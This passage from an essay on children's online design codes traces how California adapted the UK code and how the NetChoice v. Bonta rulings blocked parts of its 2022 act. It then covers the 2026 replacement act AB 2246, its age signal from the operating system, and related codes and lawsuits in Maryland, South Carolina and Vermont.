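The bill as introduced followed the stronger version, requiring companies to consider children's best interests and to put children's privacy, safety and well-being ahead of profit when they conflicted. The chamber and TechNet objected that even two parents in one household might disagree about what is best for a child. Committee staff agreed that the idea depended heavily on the facts and was hard to write into a statute. In April Wicks agreed to move it to the act's findings, where it could guide judges without being binding. Since 5Rights had presented the principle as part of the core of the code,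 this change is good evidence that Californian legislators did more than pass a British draft. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children's Online Data and Privacy* (2022) still said that the act "requires online platforms to consider the best interest of child users".

The phrase "best interests of children" survived in four binding provisions of the California law, on default settings, profiling, data collection and the reuse of data, where it is part of an exception. Under the UK code, a company can depart from a high-privacy default if it shows a compelling reason, taking account of the child's best interests. In California, the company must show a compelling reason that the different setting is itself in the best interests of children, which excludes other legitimate reasons that the UK wording leaves room for.

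The ICO made allowance for news publishers, but in California a publisher that left profiling on by default would have to prove that profiling is good for children as a group or that its service can't work without it. It would also need appropriate safeguards.

It would also have little guidance on what counts as proof. Without the UN convention behind them, American courts mostly use "best interests" in family cases, where a judge decides about one child after hearing the facts. In March 2026 an appeals court relied on this difference to find the phrase too vague for rules about millions of unknown children (Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* quotes the passage). Carlos Gutierrez of the LGBT Technology Partnership, with Alvarado and Jackson, also worried that if other states copied the undefined phrase, hostile officials could use it against material for gay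 and transgender teenagers. The ICO's published guidance makes that harder in Britain.

### Which changes California had to make

Some of the differences came from American law. The UK code can contain few commands because it interprets the GDPR's general duties. California had no rule requiring a lawful basis for every use of data, so guidance would have had much less to interpret, and the sponsors needed a statute with its own duties. Wicks also couldn't change the fact that the United States had not ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. These points support Legrand's prediction, since "best interests" lost most of its meaning without the convention. The coverage test fits Watson's account, because lawyers replaced a foreign phrase with factors from a federal rule they already trusted.

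California chose to make most of the other changes. It could have kept a specialist regulator, because it already had one in its privacy agency. In the act's findings, the legislature praised the agency's "substantial and growing expertise", but it let the agency appoint only two of the working group's ten members. The June amendments limited enforcement to the Attorney General and ruled out private lawsuits, but the legislature could have made those changes and kept the agency's duty to write regulations. American law did not require a penalty for each child, or a right to cure that depended on paperwork. The act could also have defined best interests by listing the rights that the ICO takes from the convention, and could have included a sentence applying proportionality to every duty.

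The legislature could also have left out the content question and asked only about data, recommendations and design features, as some of the assessment's eight questions already did. It may have added the list in response to complaints that the bill was vague. If so, this attempt at clarity created the provision that was easiest to attack under the First Amendment, a risk the ICO did not face when it wrote its guidance.

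## How the courts took California's 2022 law apart

NetChoice sued on 14 December 2022, three months after Newsom signed the act and more than 18 months before companies had to comply with it. The complaint claimed that the act restricted speech, was too vague, allowed unreasonable searches and burdened trade between states. It also claimed that two federal laws overrode the act: COPPA, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The courts have based their rulings almost entirely on the speech and vagueness claims. All four rulings concern preliminary injunctions and came before any trial.

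In the table, "released" means that a ruling lifted the block on a provision. It does not mean that the judges approved it.

| Provision | September 2023 | August 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 | Reason for the latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments and the 90-day cure period | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Assessments probably violate the First Amendment, and the cure period depends on them |
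| Four limits on using children's data, including profiling | Blocked | Released | Blocked | Blocked | Probably too vague |
| Ban on dark patterns | Blocked | Released | Blocked | Blocked | Probably too vague |
| Age estimation | Blocked | Released | Blocked | Released | NetChoice's evidence fell short |
| Coverage test | Not at issue | Not at issue | Ground for blocking the whole act | Released | NetChoice's evidence fell short |
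| Duty to enforce published policies | Blocked | Released | Blocked | Unclear | The state did not appeal on this point |
| High-privacy defaults | Blocked | Released | Blocked with the whole act | Released | No separate challenge in 2025 |
| Location off by default | Blocked with the whole act | Released | Blocked with the whole act | Released | No separate challenge at any stage |

### The first injunction

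Judge Beth Labson Freeman, of the federal district court in San Jose, blocked the whole act on 18 September 2023. Judge Milan Smith summarises her reasoning in his appeal opinion, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). Freeman relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated a limit on the sale and use of pharmacy records as a limit on speech. If the same is true of children's data, almost every privacy rule in the act regulates speech, including a rule against selling a child's location. Freeman assumed that the milder test for commercial speech applied and accepted that California had a substantial interest in protecting children. She still found that all 13 provisions NetChoice had challenged would probably fail, because California had not shown that they would protect children without restricting more speech than necessary.

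Freeman also blocked the provisions NetChoice hadn't challenged. She thought the state could not enforce them as the legislature had planned without the assessments, on which the 90-day cure period depended.

California appealed. On 1 July 2024, the day the act should have taken effect, the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The justices agreed with NetChoice that a company exercises editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects, when it chooses which posts to show. But they also found that the lower courts had not applied the full test for striking down a whole law on free-speech grounds. The challenger must establish which activities the law regulates, and whose, then show which of those applications are unconstitutional and weigh them against the rest. The parties in *Moody* had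 mostly argued about the best-known feeds of the largest platforms, and neither side in the California case had given the test much attention.

### Why the impact assessment failed

On 16 August 2024, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept the block on the impact assessment and the provisions that refer to it, and lifted the rest of the block.

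NetChoice could challenge the assessment requirement as a whole, even after *Moody*, because it raises the same problem for every company. Each one must consider whether its service could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content. The act requires companies to answer its eight questions only where applicable, and Smith accepted that some companies would find no such risk. But they would still have to consider the question to find out, whether they run a maths-practice site or Instagram.

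One objection to the question was that it compels speech, since companies have to write down opinions about harm to children and give them to the state on request. California replied that the reports were incidental to a law about data and stayed confidential. The judges thought the main effect of this provision was to make companies write opinions, whatever the rest of the act did. As for confidentiality, the Supreme Court had already applied the First Amendment to information that California demanded only for its own use, in a 2021 case about charities' donor lists.

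The other objection was that the act made companies censor on the state's behalf, because they had to act on the risks they identified. Smith compared this to a 1968 case in which Dallas required cinemas to tell the city whether films were suitable for children. California answered that the duty to reduce risks mentions only data practices, not content. But the act ties those practices to the eight questions, and the judges considered five of them to be mainly about content.

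At the hearing, California argued more narrowly that a company could estimate how likely children were to encounter harmful material without deciding what was harmful. Its example was a student who looks up eating disorders for a school project and then sees more posts about them because of profiling. The judges replied that the company can't tell whether those posts are a risk until it decides which posts about eating disorders are harmful. This objection is hard to answer, since a recovery forum and a post praising starvation are both about eating disorders.

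The judges applied strict scrutiny, which required California to use the least restrictive means available. The milder test for commercial speech did not apply because an impact assessment doesn't advertise anything. The lenient test that courts use for nutrition labels did not apply either, because an opinion about whether a post harms teenagers is neither plain fact nor uncontroversial.

Smith named three milder options: encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters, teaching families to use them, and relying on existing criminal law. He also quoted a brief in which the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the duty would reach mental health communities, news about school shootings and climate change, and teenagers' own posts about a breakup or a death in the family. The judges proposed the three options as ways to deal with harmful content. They would be poor substitutes for a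 design code, because filters and education put the work back on parents. For data and design, the judges said, California could have required reports that didn't refer to harmful content.

That distinction limits the ruling. Elizabeth Denham, who ran the ICO when it wrote the British code, filed a brief in the case. So did the Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology, which warned that blocking California's assessment would endanger similar, widespread requirements elsewhere. Smith thought the warning misplaced, writing that a duty to measure and report some kinds of risk "might not create a problem". He objected to this one because the risk was exposure to disfavored speech. The judges left open whether a shorter assessment covering only sensitive data and features that prolong use would survive. On this reasoning, California might have been able to require the photo app to assess its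 friend map, but not the dieting posts in its feed.

The judges lifted the injunction on the other provisions because Freeman had mainly considered their effect on social media companies, which are only some of the businesses covered. They weren't sure that a dark pattern is speech. Briefs in the case gave infinite scroll, autoplay and Snapchat's "streaks" as examples of dark patterns. The duty to explain policies in language that children understand always compels speech, but most of that speech is probably factual, which makes the duty easier to defend.

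Companies also lost the law's 90-day cure period in this ruling. That provision's text refers to the impact assessment, so the judges blocked both. A company that broke one of the rules the judges unblocked would have no right to a warning.

### The second injunction

California agreed to wait until 5 April 2025 to enforce the provisions that were no longer blocked. NetChoice returned to Freeman, now arguing that the act's coverage test, "likely to be accessed by children", was unconstitutional. Because the act applies only to companies that meet that test, NetChoice would not have to analyze each rule separately.

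Freeman agreed and blocked the whole act again on 13 March 2025. She reasoned that a company has to examine its content, such as cartoons, games or music, to know whether children are likely to use its service (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). She concluded that the act therefore singles out a type of content, and that every rule in it must pass strict scrutiny. She relied on rulings against laws in Utah, Mississippi and Ohio. The Ohio judge had objected to that state's exemptions for news and product-review sites, but had decided that covering websites aimed at children did not make a law content-based. Freeman said she disagreed on that point.

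California made the judge's decision easier. The state argued that strict scrutiny did not apply but did not try to show that the law would pass it. It also failed to name a single application of the law that did not involve speech.

The experts disagreed about the evidence of harm. Jenny Radesky, a doctor who testified for the state, linked being online to lost sleep, bullying and sexual exploitation, among other harms. NetChoice's expert, the psychology professor Christopher Ferguson, said that nobody had established that online media cause mental health problems. Freeman concluded that with the experts in conflict, the state had not met the burden that strict scrutiny placed on it.

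Megan Iorio (2025), in *Judge in California Age-Appropriate Design Code Case Gets the First Amendment Wrong*, objected that this reasoning cast doubt on every law that gives children special protection online, including COPPA. Iorio works for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group that supported the act. The objection has some basis, because COPPA's regulations also use content to identify the services they cover.

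In case the appeals court rejected the new theory, Freeman also examined seven of the rules separately. She found that the duty to enforce published policies would let the state second-guess editorial decisions. *The New York Times*, for example, asks commenters to debate without attacking, and an attorney general might define an attack differently. She found that age estimation probably violated the First Amendment, because companies would have to either collect private information or limit adults to what suits a child. NetChoice's free-speech challenge to the data limits and the dark-pattern ban failed because it could not say clearly which uses it was challenging, but she held that those rules were too vague. NetChoice did not win on its claims about COPPA, Section 230 and interstate trade because the parties had argued them too briefly.

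Freeman's final ground was that the legislature would not have passed the act without the cure period. The June 2022 version of the bill had no such period. Legislators added one of 45 days on 11 August and extended it to 90 days on 22 August, a week before the final Senate vote. In support, NetChoice argued that legislators who referred regulators to guidance from Britain's ICO had not intended heavy penalties without warning.

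The order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California also describes the rules as coming "directly from a law enacted in the United Kingdom", with the First Amendment left to the courts. "Directly" is an overstatement because legislators had changed so much, but they kept the phrases that Freeman found too vague, "best interests" and "detrimental".

### What NetChoice failed to prove

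The same three appeals judges ruled again on 12 March 2026. Smith (2026), in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, first dealt with the coverage test. California now gave examples it had not given Judge Freeman, pointing out that children can use Lyft and Waymo for rides, Ticketmaster and StubHub for tickets, and Venmo for payments. If enough children do, the act covers those companies regardless of their content.

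The judges decided that meeting any one of the six indicators is enough to satisfy the coverage test. Two of the indicators concern the audience, one based on reliable evidence and the other on the company's own research. A ticket seller can check these using data about its users, without looking at what it publishes. Two others, on advertisements marketed to children and on features such as cartoons and music, may well require a company to review its content. Because the test affects companies differently, NetChoice could not treat it as raising the same constitutional problem every time it is applied.

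After that, NetChoice had to show how the act applies to all the services it covers, but it had described only companies that publish content. Smith wrote that perhaps few children use ride-hailing apps, but that Freeman had made no findings on the question and the evidence did not settle it. The judges did not decide whether any of the six indicators regulates speech, and they told Freeman to reconsider the scope of the test.

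This standard is hard to meet for anyone challenging an internet law. The judges quoted a description in *Moody* of the task as "daunting, if not impossible", and in September 2025 another Ninth Circuit panel, ruling on California's law on addictive social media feeds, had conceded that it might be unrealistic. The judges suggested that NetChoice could have challenged the act on behalf of particular members instead. But a company that sues before anyone has enforced a law must show a genuine threat of enforcement. Freeman had refused an injunction on this basis in 2025, when NetChoice made the argument in one sentence and did not address the threat. A new law with no record of enforcement may therefore be hard to challenge by either route.

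The age-estimation rule survived for a similar reason. Freeman had read it as requiring companies to work out which content suits each age, but the judges pointed out that it doesn't mention restricting content. A company must either estimate ages or give everyone the children's privacy protections. A company that does the latter may publish what it likes. Freeman had also not addressed California's evidence of ways to estimate age without collecting more data.

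NetChoice may still have had a good argument here. The age rule requires a level of certainty that fits the risks from a company's "data management practices". In 2024 the judges held that this phrase, as used in the impact assessment requirement, covers the questions about harmful content. If it means the same in the age rule, the rule may also require companies to judge content. Smith noticed the problem, found that neither side had developed it, and sent it back to Freeman.

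The judges also lifted the part of the injunction that rested on the cure period. Freeman had inferred from the timing that the cure period got the bill passed, but the August 2022 amendments had also changed other provisions, including the age and dark-pattern rules. The judges could not tell whether legislators would have preferred what remained of the act to no act.

### Why the data and dark-pattern rules failed

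The rulings on vagueness are different because they rested on the wording of the law. The judges read five rules and concluded that a company could not tell what they prohibited, and more evidence about the internet would not have changed that conclusion.

The first data rule bans using a child's information in a way the company knows, or has reason to know, is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. California said the phrase had a plain meaning and gave examples such as connecting a child to a sexual abuser or recommending tobacco. Smith called these extreme cases. The act gives no guidance on harder ones like lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. It also refers to "a child" in the singular, so a company with millions of young users might be liable for the reaction of one.

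California argued that the words "reason to know" protected companies, and cited a law that punishes people who sell a chemical with reasonable cause to believe the buyer will use it to make illegal drugs. The comparison fails because the seller knows that the buyer's plan to make drugs is the fact that matters, while a company can't judge whether it had reason to know of a "material detriment" without knowing what counts as one.

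The other three data rules, on profiling, unnecessary collection and reuse, failed because they made an exception for practices in "the best interests of children". California relied on the phrase's settled meaning in family law, but the judges held that a company could not use a standard for deciding about one child to determine in advance what is best for all its young users.

In these three rules, the vague phrase is in an exception that helps companies, and the injunction blocks both the exception and the prohibition. A flat ban on profiling children would have been stricter and clearer. The rule that keeps precise location off by default allows exceptions only where collection is "strictly necessary", and NetChoice has never challenged that rule separately.

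The dark-pattern ban has a similar history. California law already defines a dark pattern as an interface that undermines a user's choice. The act bans using one to get children to hand over unneeded data, give up privacy protections, or do anything materially detrimental to themselves. By 2025 NetChoice had told Freeman it was not challenging the first two bans, which are fairly clear. She still blocked the whole provision because of the third, and the appeals judges affirmed her decision.

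Which rules stayed blocked depended partly on which ones NetChoice chose to challenge. The duty to give children high-privacy settings by default contains the same "best interests of children" exception as the blocked data rules. But that duty was not among the seven NetChoice challenged separately in 2025, and the 2026 ruling lifted the block on it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the terms the judges rejected appear in other states' codes, which could invite new lawsuits.

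### Two sides claim a victory

Both sides claimed victory in March 2026. Common Sense Media's *Statement on NetChoice v. Bonta Ruling* (2026) said the court had "upheld the constitutionality" of the act, but the judges found only that NetChoice had not proved its case against the coverage test and the age rule, and they affirmed the block on five other rules. MLex's *NetChoice calls appeals court decision on Calif. kids' code 'a major victory'* (2026) reported that NetChoice described the act as "hanging on by a thread" and promised to make a full showing before Freeman.

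NetChoice counts five of the six substantive provisions it challenged as still blocked. That is accurate for the provisions in that appeal but leaves out the duty to enforce published policies. California had not appealed the block on that duty, yet the judges lifted all of the injunction except the parts covering the five vague provisions, so the duty's status is uncertain.

The underlying disagreement is about what the act regulates. NetChoice calls it a "Speech Code" because companies would have to determine users' ages and restrict what they see. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also sees the act as regulating speech and filed briefs in both appeals. EPIC and the state say it regulates data and product design. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024) describes even the impact assessment as a duty to check whether a company's handling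 of data directs children toward harmful content. To do that, a company must still decide which content is harmful.

The ACLU of Northern California (2024) took a position between the two. It argued that laws on collecting and using data can survive intermediate scrutiny, that rules requiring factual disclosures about data face a milder test, and that strict scrutiny applies to content-based burdens like those in California's act. The appeals judges have come fairly close to this position. They applied strict scrutiny to the assessment because its questions concerned content, and they rejected the idea that a law about children's data must regulate speech in every provision. But they have not settled whether dark patterns are speech, or how far *Sorrell* protects the use of children's data.

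EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) treats the 2026 ruling mainly as a rebuke to NetChoice for bringing sweeping challenges without evidence, which is a fair account of the half of the ruling about coverage and age. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026), Ariel Fox Johnson, who wrote Common Sense Media's brief supporting the act, also sees guidance for legislators in the ruling.

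### What happened to the act

The case went back to Freeman's court, as Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains. The appeals court's decision took effect on 3 April 2026, and the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026) reports that many of the act's provisions came into force that day, 21 months late. If the 14-year-old with the photo app lived in California, the company had to keep her precise location off by default and give her high-privacy settings. The specific rule against profiling her by default remained blocked. If the company broke one of the rules in force, the Attorney General could sue without first giving it 90 days to fix the violation.

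Holland & Knight thought the act might still go unenforced for some time, because California had agreed to a temporary stay when NetChoice renewed its challenge after the 2024 ruling. In September 2026 the state repealed and replaced the act. A repeal usually leaves a court with nothing to block, unless the state can still seek penalties for earlier violations, so Freeman may never have to decide whether the coverage test regulates speech or whether the age rule requires companies to judge content.

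## How later laws were rewritten to survive in court

Several states had passed codes by the time California repealed its 2022 act. Maryland passed its code in 2024, Nebraska and Vermont in 2025, and South Carolina, Illinois and New Jersey in 2026. Nebraska also amended its code in April 2026. These legislatures could all follow the California case, and they all had to draft a law that made companies think about children without ordering them to judge which speech is harmful.

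Governor Newsom signed California's replacement act, AB 2246, on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares it with the UK code, the 2022 act and Maryland's code, which closely follows the 2022 act.

| Text | Impact assessment | Best interests | Duty of care | Feature controls | Age assurance | Audit | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2020 | Required before launch | A primary consideration in design | None in the code | High-privacy defaults; limits on profiling, location and nudging | Certainty that fits the risk, or protect everyone | None | ICO |
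| California, 2022 | Required, but blocked by the courts | An exception the business must prove | None | Similar to the UK's | Estimate ages, or protect everyone | None | Attorney General |
| Maryland, 2024 | Required for each product by 1 April 2026 | A duty, defined through four harms | Covered by the best-interests duty | Limits on data use, profiling and dark patterns | Covers services that should know a user is a child | None | Attorney General and consumer protection division |
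| California, 2026 | Removed | Removed | Reasonable steps to prevent four harms | High-privacy defaults; limits on profiling, location and dark patterns | Age signal from the operating system, or protect everyone | None | Attorney General and public prosecutors |

### Maryland changes the question

Maryland's legislature passed its code in April 2024, seven months after Judge Freeman blocked California's act and four months before the Ninth Circuit explained what was wrong with the impact assessment. Maryland's drafters therefore knew a design code could fail in court, but not which parts a higher court would reject. According to The Daily Record's *Big Tech lawsuit over MD 'Kids Code' can move forward, judge rules* (2025), the state's attorney general, Anthony Brown, approved the bill as "not clearly unconstitutional" but warned of "some risk" that a judge would see it as regulating speech.

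Maryland kept the assessment and changed what companies had to assess. California had asked whether a design could expose children to harmful content. Maryland asks whether each product complies with a duty to act in children's best interests, and the statute defines those interests. As quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the definition requires a company to use data and design products in a way that does not benefit the company "to the detriment of children" and result in one of these harms:

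1. foreseeable and material physical or financial harm
2. severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
3. a highly offensive intrusion on a child's reasonable expectation of privacy
4. discrimination, for example on the basis of race, religion, disability or sexual orientation

The "and" before the list could mean that a company must avoid both the unfair benefit and the harm, or that it breaks the rule only when both occur together. Even so, the definition improves on California's act, which defined neither "harm" nor "best interests." None of the four harms in the list refers to content.

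The Maryland assessment would be fairly easy to write for the photo app's friend map. An adult might use the map to find and physically harm a child, and the company can see that risk without judging anyone's posts. The dieting posts in the feed are harder to assess because the company has to consider whether using a girl's viewing history to choose her posts could foreseeably cause severe emotional harm, and that depends on which posts it would show her. California lost on the same point in 2024. Maryland also weakened its own list by telling companies to consider "any other factor" that may count against a product.

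Two smaller changes may help Maryland more. California's six indicators of a service "likely to be accessed by children" include design elements such as cartoons, music and celebrities, which a company can hardly check for without reviewing its content. Maryland replaced that indicator with one that covers any service that knows or should know that a user is a child. Its law also makes clear that meeting any one indicator is enough, which was unclear in California's act until the Ninth Circuit settled it in 2026.

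The other change was to companies' right to a warning. California's 90-day cure period depended on the impact assessment, so it was blocked along with the assessment. Maryland gives notice and time to fix violations to companies that substantially comply with the code as a whole, so that right could survive even if a court blocked the assessment.

### Duties of care and audits

South Carolina's act, signed on 5 February 2026, starts from a general duty, which Morrison Foerster's *The Youth Panic Playbook* (2026) describes as one of "reasonable care" to prevent listed harms, including "compulsive usage" and "severe emotional distress". Companies must assess how their recommendation systems, interfaces and engagement features affect minors and make changes accordingly. These duties applied as soon as the governor signed the act, whereas the UK had given companies a one-year grace period. DLA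 Piper's *South Carolina enacts Age-Appropriate Design Code Act amid emerging legal challenges* (2026) ranks the act among the most prescriptive children's online safety laws so far.

A duty to prevent compulsive use is easier to separate from speech than a duty to prevent exposure to harmful content, because autoplay can keep a child watching regardless of what the video is about. Emotional distress is harder to separate from speech, since a cruel message or a sad film can cause it.

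Other drafters dropped the written assessment or replaced it with an audit. California itself chose an audit for companion chatbots, which are AI systems built to sustain a human-like social relationship with a user. Orrick, a law firm that tracks state online safety laws, lists a 2026 California act that requires an independent child safety audit by 2029 and at least every two years after that. A company that hires an outside auditor doesn't have to write opinions about its own product. It could still object that the state is making it pay for someone else's opinions, so an audit may not avoid the free-speech problem entirely.

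### California removes its own assessment

AB 2246 began in February 2026 as a trivial amendment to cannabis law. In March it became a bill about a report on social media, according to drafts and a bill history published by CalMatters (2026), a non-profit news organisation. On 6 April, less than four weeks after the Ninth Circuit's second ruling, Buffy Wicks replaced the text with a new design code. Children Now, a Californian advocacy group, sponsored the bill. Legislative staff did not list 5Rights, which had sponsored the 2022 act, among the supporters.

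The legislature's own analysts stated the purpose openly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the bill as copying most of the old act while "omitting the portions that the Ninth Circuit has deemed unconstitutional". It lists these as the impact assessment, its related provisions, and the phrases "materially detrimental" and "best interests". In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), staff wrote that the changes "excise the concepts that the court found unconstitutionally vague".

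The bill changed again before it passed, so analyses from April and June do not describe the law Newsom signed. The next table compares the 2022 act with the bill as enacted.

| Rule | 2022 act | Replacement act |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | High privacy, unless another setting is in children's best interests | High privacy, with no exception |
| Profiling by default | Allowed with safeguards if the service needs it or it is in children's best interests | Allowed with safeguards if the service needs it or it is necessary to improve a child's safety, privacy or education |
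| Collecting unneeded data | Banned, unless in children's best interests | Banned, apart from exceptions in the state's consumer privacy law |
| Reusing data | Banned, unless in children's best interests | Banned, apart from uses such as security, auditing and "system improvement" |
| Harmful uses of data | Banned if "materially detrimental" to a child | Removed |
| Dark patterns | Banned for taking data, weakening privacy or causing detrimental actions | Ban on causing detrimental actions removed |
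| Enforcing published policies | Required | Removed |
| Right to a warning | 90 days, if assessments were in order | Removed |
| Maximum penalty per affected child | $2,500 if negligent, $7,500 if intentional | $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |

Removing "best interests" made several rules stricter, because that vague exception had given companies a way out. The new default-settings rule has no such exception. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had told the Senate committee that the draft's flat ban on profiling removed a "safety valve". They pointed out that platforms use profiling to keep borderline content away from minors, so a ban could leave teenagers seeing more of it. This was a good argument, and legislators partly accepted it. The enacted text allows profiling that is necessary for a child's safety if the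 company shows that it has appropriate safeguards.

The exception for "system improvement" could be much wider, because the act doesn't define the term and a company might claim that almost any analysis of children's behaviour improves its system.

The bill was written to cure vagueness, but a drafting error left its dark-pattern rule ambiguous. The 2022 act listed three banned purposes, separated by commas. When drafters deleted the purpose about detrimental actions, they left no comma or "or" between the other two. As enacted, the rule bans using dark patterns to lead children to provide more data than expected "to forego privacy protections". The Senate committee's staff read this as two separate bans, which is clearly the intended meaning, but a company could argue that the words describe only one.

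### What the August amendments added

An earlier version of the bill replaced the "materially detrimental" rule with a ban on using data in ways that would cause an "average child" significant mental suffering or discrimination. Opponents said the Ninth Circuit had recently found similar wording about mental suffering too vague in a related case. On 21 August, six days before the Senate vote, legislators replaced the ban with a duty of care.

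Under the new duty, a company must take reasonable steps to prevent four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and discrimination. Maryland's list is very close, with the same four items in the same order. That makes Maryland's law the most obvious source, though the similarity does not prove that California copied it. If it did, California was borrowing from a law modeled on its own earlier code, which had been the American template.

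Some of the differences from Maryland's wording respond to the Ninth Circuit, which objected to the 2022 act's reference to harm to "a child". The new duty covers emotional harm to "a reasonable child". Courts are more familiar with this kind of wording because they use a reasonable person's behaviour as the standard in ordinary negligence cases. However, the act puts seven-year-olds and 17-year-olds in one category, though reasonable children of those ages are upset by different things. The privacy and discrimination items apply only where state or federal law already protects the child.

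The act also provides that the duty does not require companies to monitor or remove users' posts, restrict lawful speech or rank content in any particular way. Maryland's code has a similar statement, but the federal judge there still declined to dismiss the speech claims. He wrote that a law aimed at non-expressive activity can face First Amendment scrutiny if it inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. Such a disclaimer may help a court interpret unclear wording, but it won't save a duty that a company can meet only by judging speech.

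Another August addition has no counterpart in the UK code. If a child or parent agrees to a contract "as a result of a design feature", the child can cancel any provision of it, including the terms of service. For example, if the photo app shows a large "accept" button and hides the alternative, a girl who accepts might later escape a clause that limits her right to sue. The act does not define "design feature", and every online contract has some design around it, so a court will have to decide how much the design must have influenced the decision to agree.

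The amendments also allowed public prosecutors to sue, as well as the Attorney General. If 100,000 teenage users are affected, the photo app's maximum penalty for one negligent violation doubles from the 2022 act's figure to $500 million. Staff expected enforcement to cost the state's Department of Justice $840,000 in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that, a modest sum for investigating companies with much larger legal budgets.

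The Assembly committee warned that "the omission of the offending provisions does not itself render the bill constitutional". Its account of the earlier rulings was somewhat optimistic, because it described the coverage test as "likely constitutional" when the judges had not decided whether any of the six indicators regulates speech. AB 2246 keeps all six, including the one about cartoons and music that Maryland had dropped. The severability clause is a more useful precaution, because it states directly that the rest of the act should survive if one part is struck down, a question that took up much of the earlier litigation.

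California may have cut more than it needed to. The Ninth Circuit had left open whether a shorter assessment, covering only sensitive data and features that prolong use, would be lawful. Legislators removed all eight questions instead of trying a shorter version. However, Orrick notes that regulations drafted under the state's general privacy law could require risk assessments for companies that process data from under-16s.

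### Moving age checks to the operating system

The 2022 act left each company to estimate its users' ages. AB 2246 refers instead to the Digital Age Assurance Act, or AB 1043, another bill by Wicks, which passed in 2025 and takes effect on the same day as the new code. It moves the first step from the app to the phone or computer. As Orrick describes the law after later amendments, it works like this:

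1. When someone sets up a device, the operating system asks the account holder for the user's age or date of birth.
2. The operating system turns this into an age bracket and makes it available to the app store and to app developers.
3. A developer must request the bracket when a user downloads and launches the app.
4. The developer must treat the bracket as the main indication of the user's age, unless it has clear and convincing information that the age is different.

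Operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to collect ages for devices that people set up before the law took effect, and developers have the same deadline for apps already in use. The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones.

In the photo app example, a parent might enter the 14-year-old's date of birth while setting up her phone. The app would receive only her age bracket, without needing her passport or a face scan, and would have to give her the children's protections. The law treats the developer as knowing her age even if it ignores the signal, and even when she later uses the same service through its website.

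This design addresses one of Judge Freeman's objections in 2025, that age estimation would make companies collect private information. It also reduces a problem the Ninth Circuit had noticed, that the age rule's phrase "data management practices" might include the assessment's questions about harmful content. AB 2246 keeps the phrase but drops the questions, so a company can more easily read the phrase as referring only to data.

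The system is weak because it relies on the age someone enters. A parent may enter the wrong year, a child may set up her own phone, or a younger brother may borrow it. The law doesn't make developers liable when someone else uses a shared device. Britain has been moving away from self-declared ages, which the ICO regards as inadequate on their own for high-risk services. California has accepted a weak check that reaches nearly every app, and companies can avoid relying on it by giving everyone the children's protections.

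The age signal may also matter under federal law, because COPPA's duties on general-audience services depend on actual knowledge of a child's age. A developer that receives a signal placing a user in a young children's age bracket will struggle to claim it didn't know.

### The lawsuits in Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont

NetChoice sued Maryland on 3 February 2025, four months after the code came into force, arguing that it violates free speech, is too vague, and conflicts with COPPA and Section 230. On its page about the case, NetChoice calls California's act "nearly identical" and expects the same result. Eric Goldman, a law professor and critic of these laws, calls the spread of the text a "California Effect" in *Challenge to Maryland's "Kid Code" Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025), and argues that advocates took up a model with obvious constitutional problems.

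On 24 November 2025, Judge Richard Bennett refused to dismiss NetChoice's challenge to Maryland's code. At that stage he had to accept NetChoice's factual allegations as true and decide only whether its claims were plausible, and he found that all eight were. He described Maryland's impact assessment as "remarkably similar" to California's, citing a comparison in NetChoice's complaint. He also thought it plausible that "best interests" was too vague even with Maryland's definition, because the code gives no measure of "severe" harm and no method for weighing a company's benefit against a child's detriment. This matters for California because its new duty of care also depends on the word "severe".

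But Bennett did not decide whether the claims were right, and he said the code stays in effect while the case continues. Companies therefore had to complete Maryland assessments by April 2026, while California still could not require its own. Some legal trackers wrongly list the Maryland code as blocked. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Advances Free Speech Challenge to Maryland 'Kids Code'* (2025) correctly reported its status the day after his ruling.

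NetChoice filed an amended complaint in April 2026, and Bennett accepted it in July. He found that the group had acted diligently, according to Mealey's *Judge Allows Amended Complaint Filing In NetChoice Challenge To Maryland Minors' Law* (2026). The new claim relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from placing excessive burdens on trade between states. NetChoice argues that websites would have to collect data on where users live or apply Maryland's rules outside Maryland, according to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026). Bennett held only that this argument was not clearly frivolous.

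In Bradford's theory, a strict rule spreads when companies find it impractical to treat one market differently. NetChoice argues that this pressure may be unconstitutional when a single state creates it. If the courts agree, they would restrict one of the main ways a state's code could affect children elsewhere.

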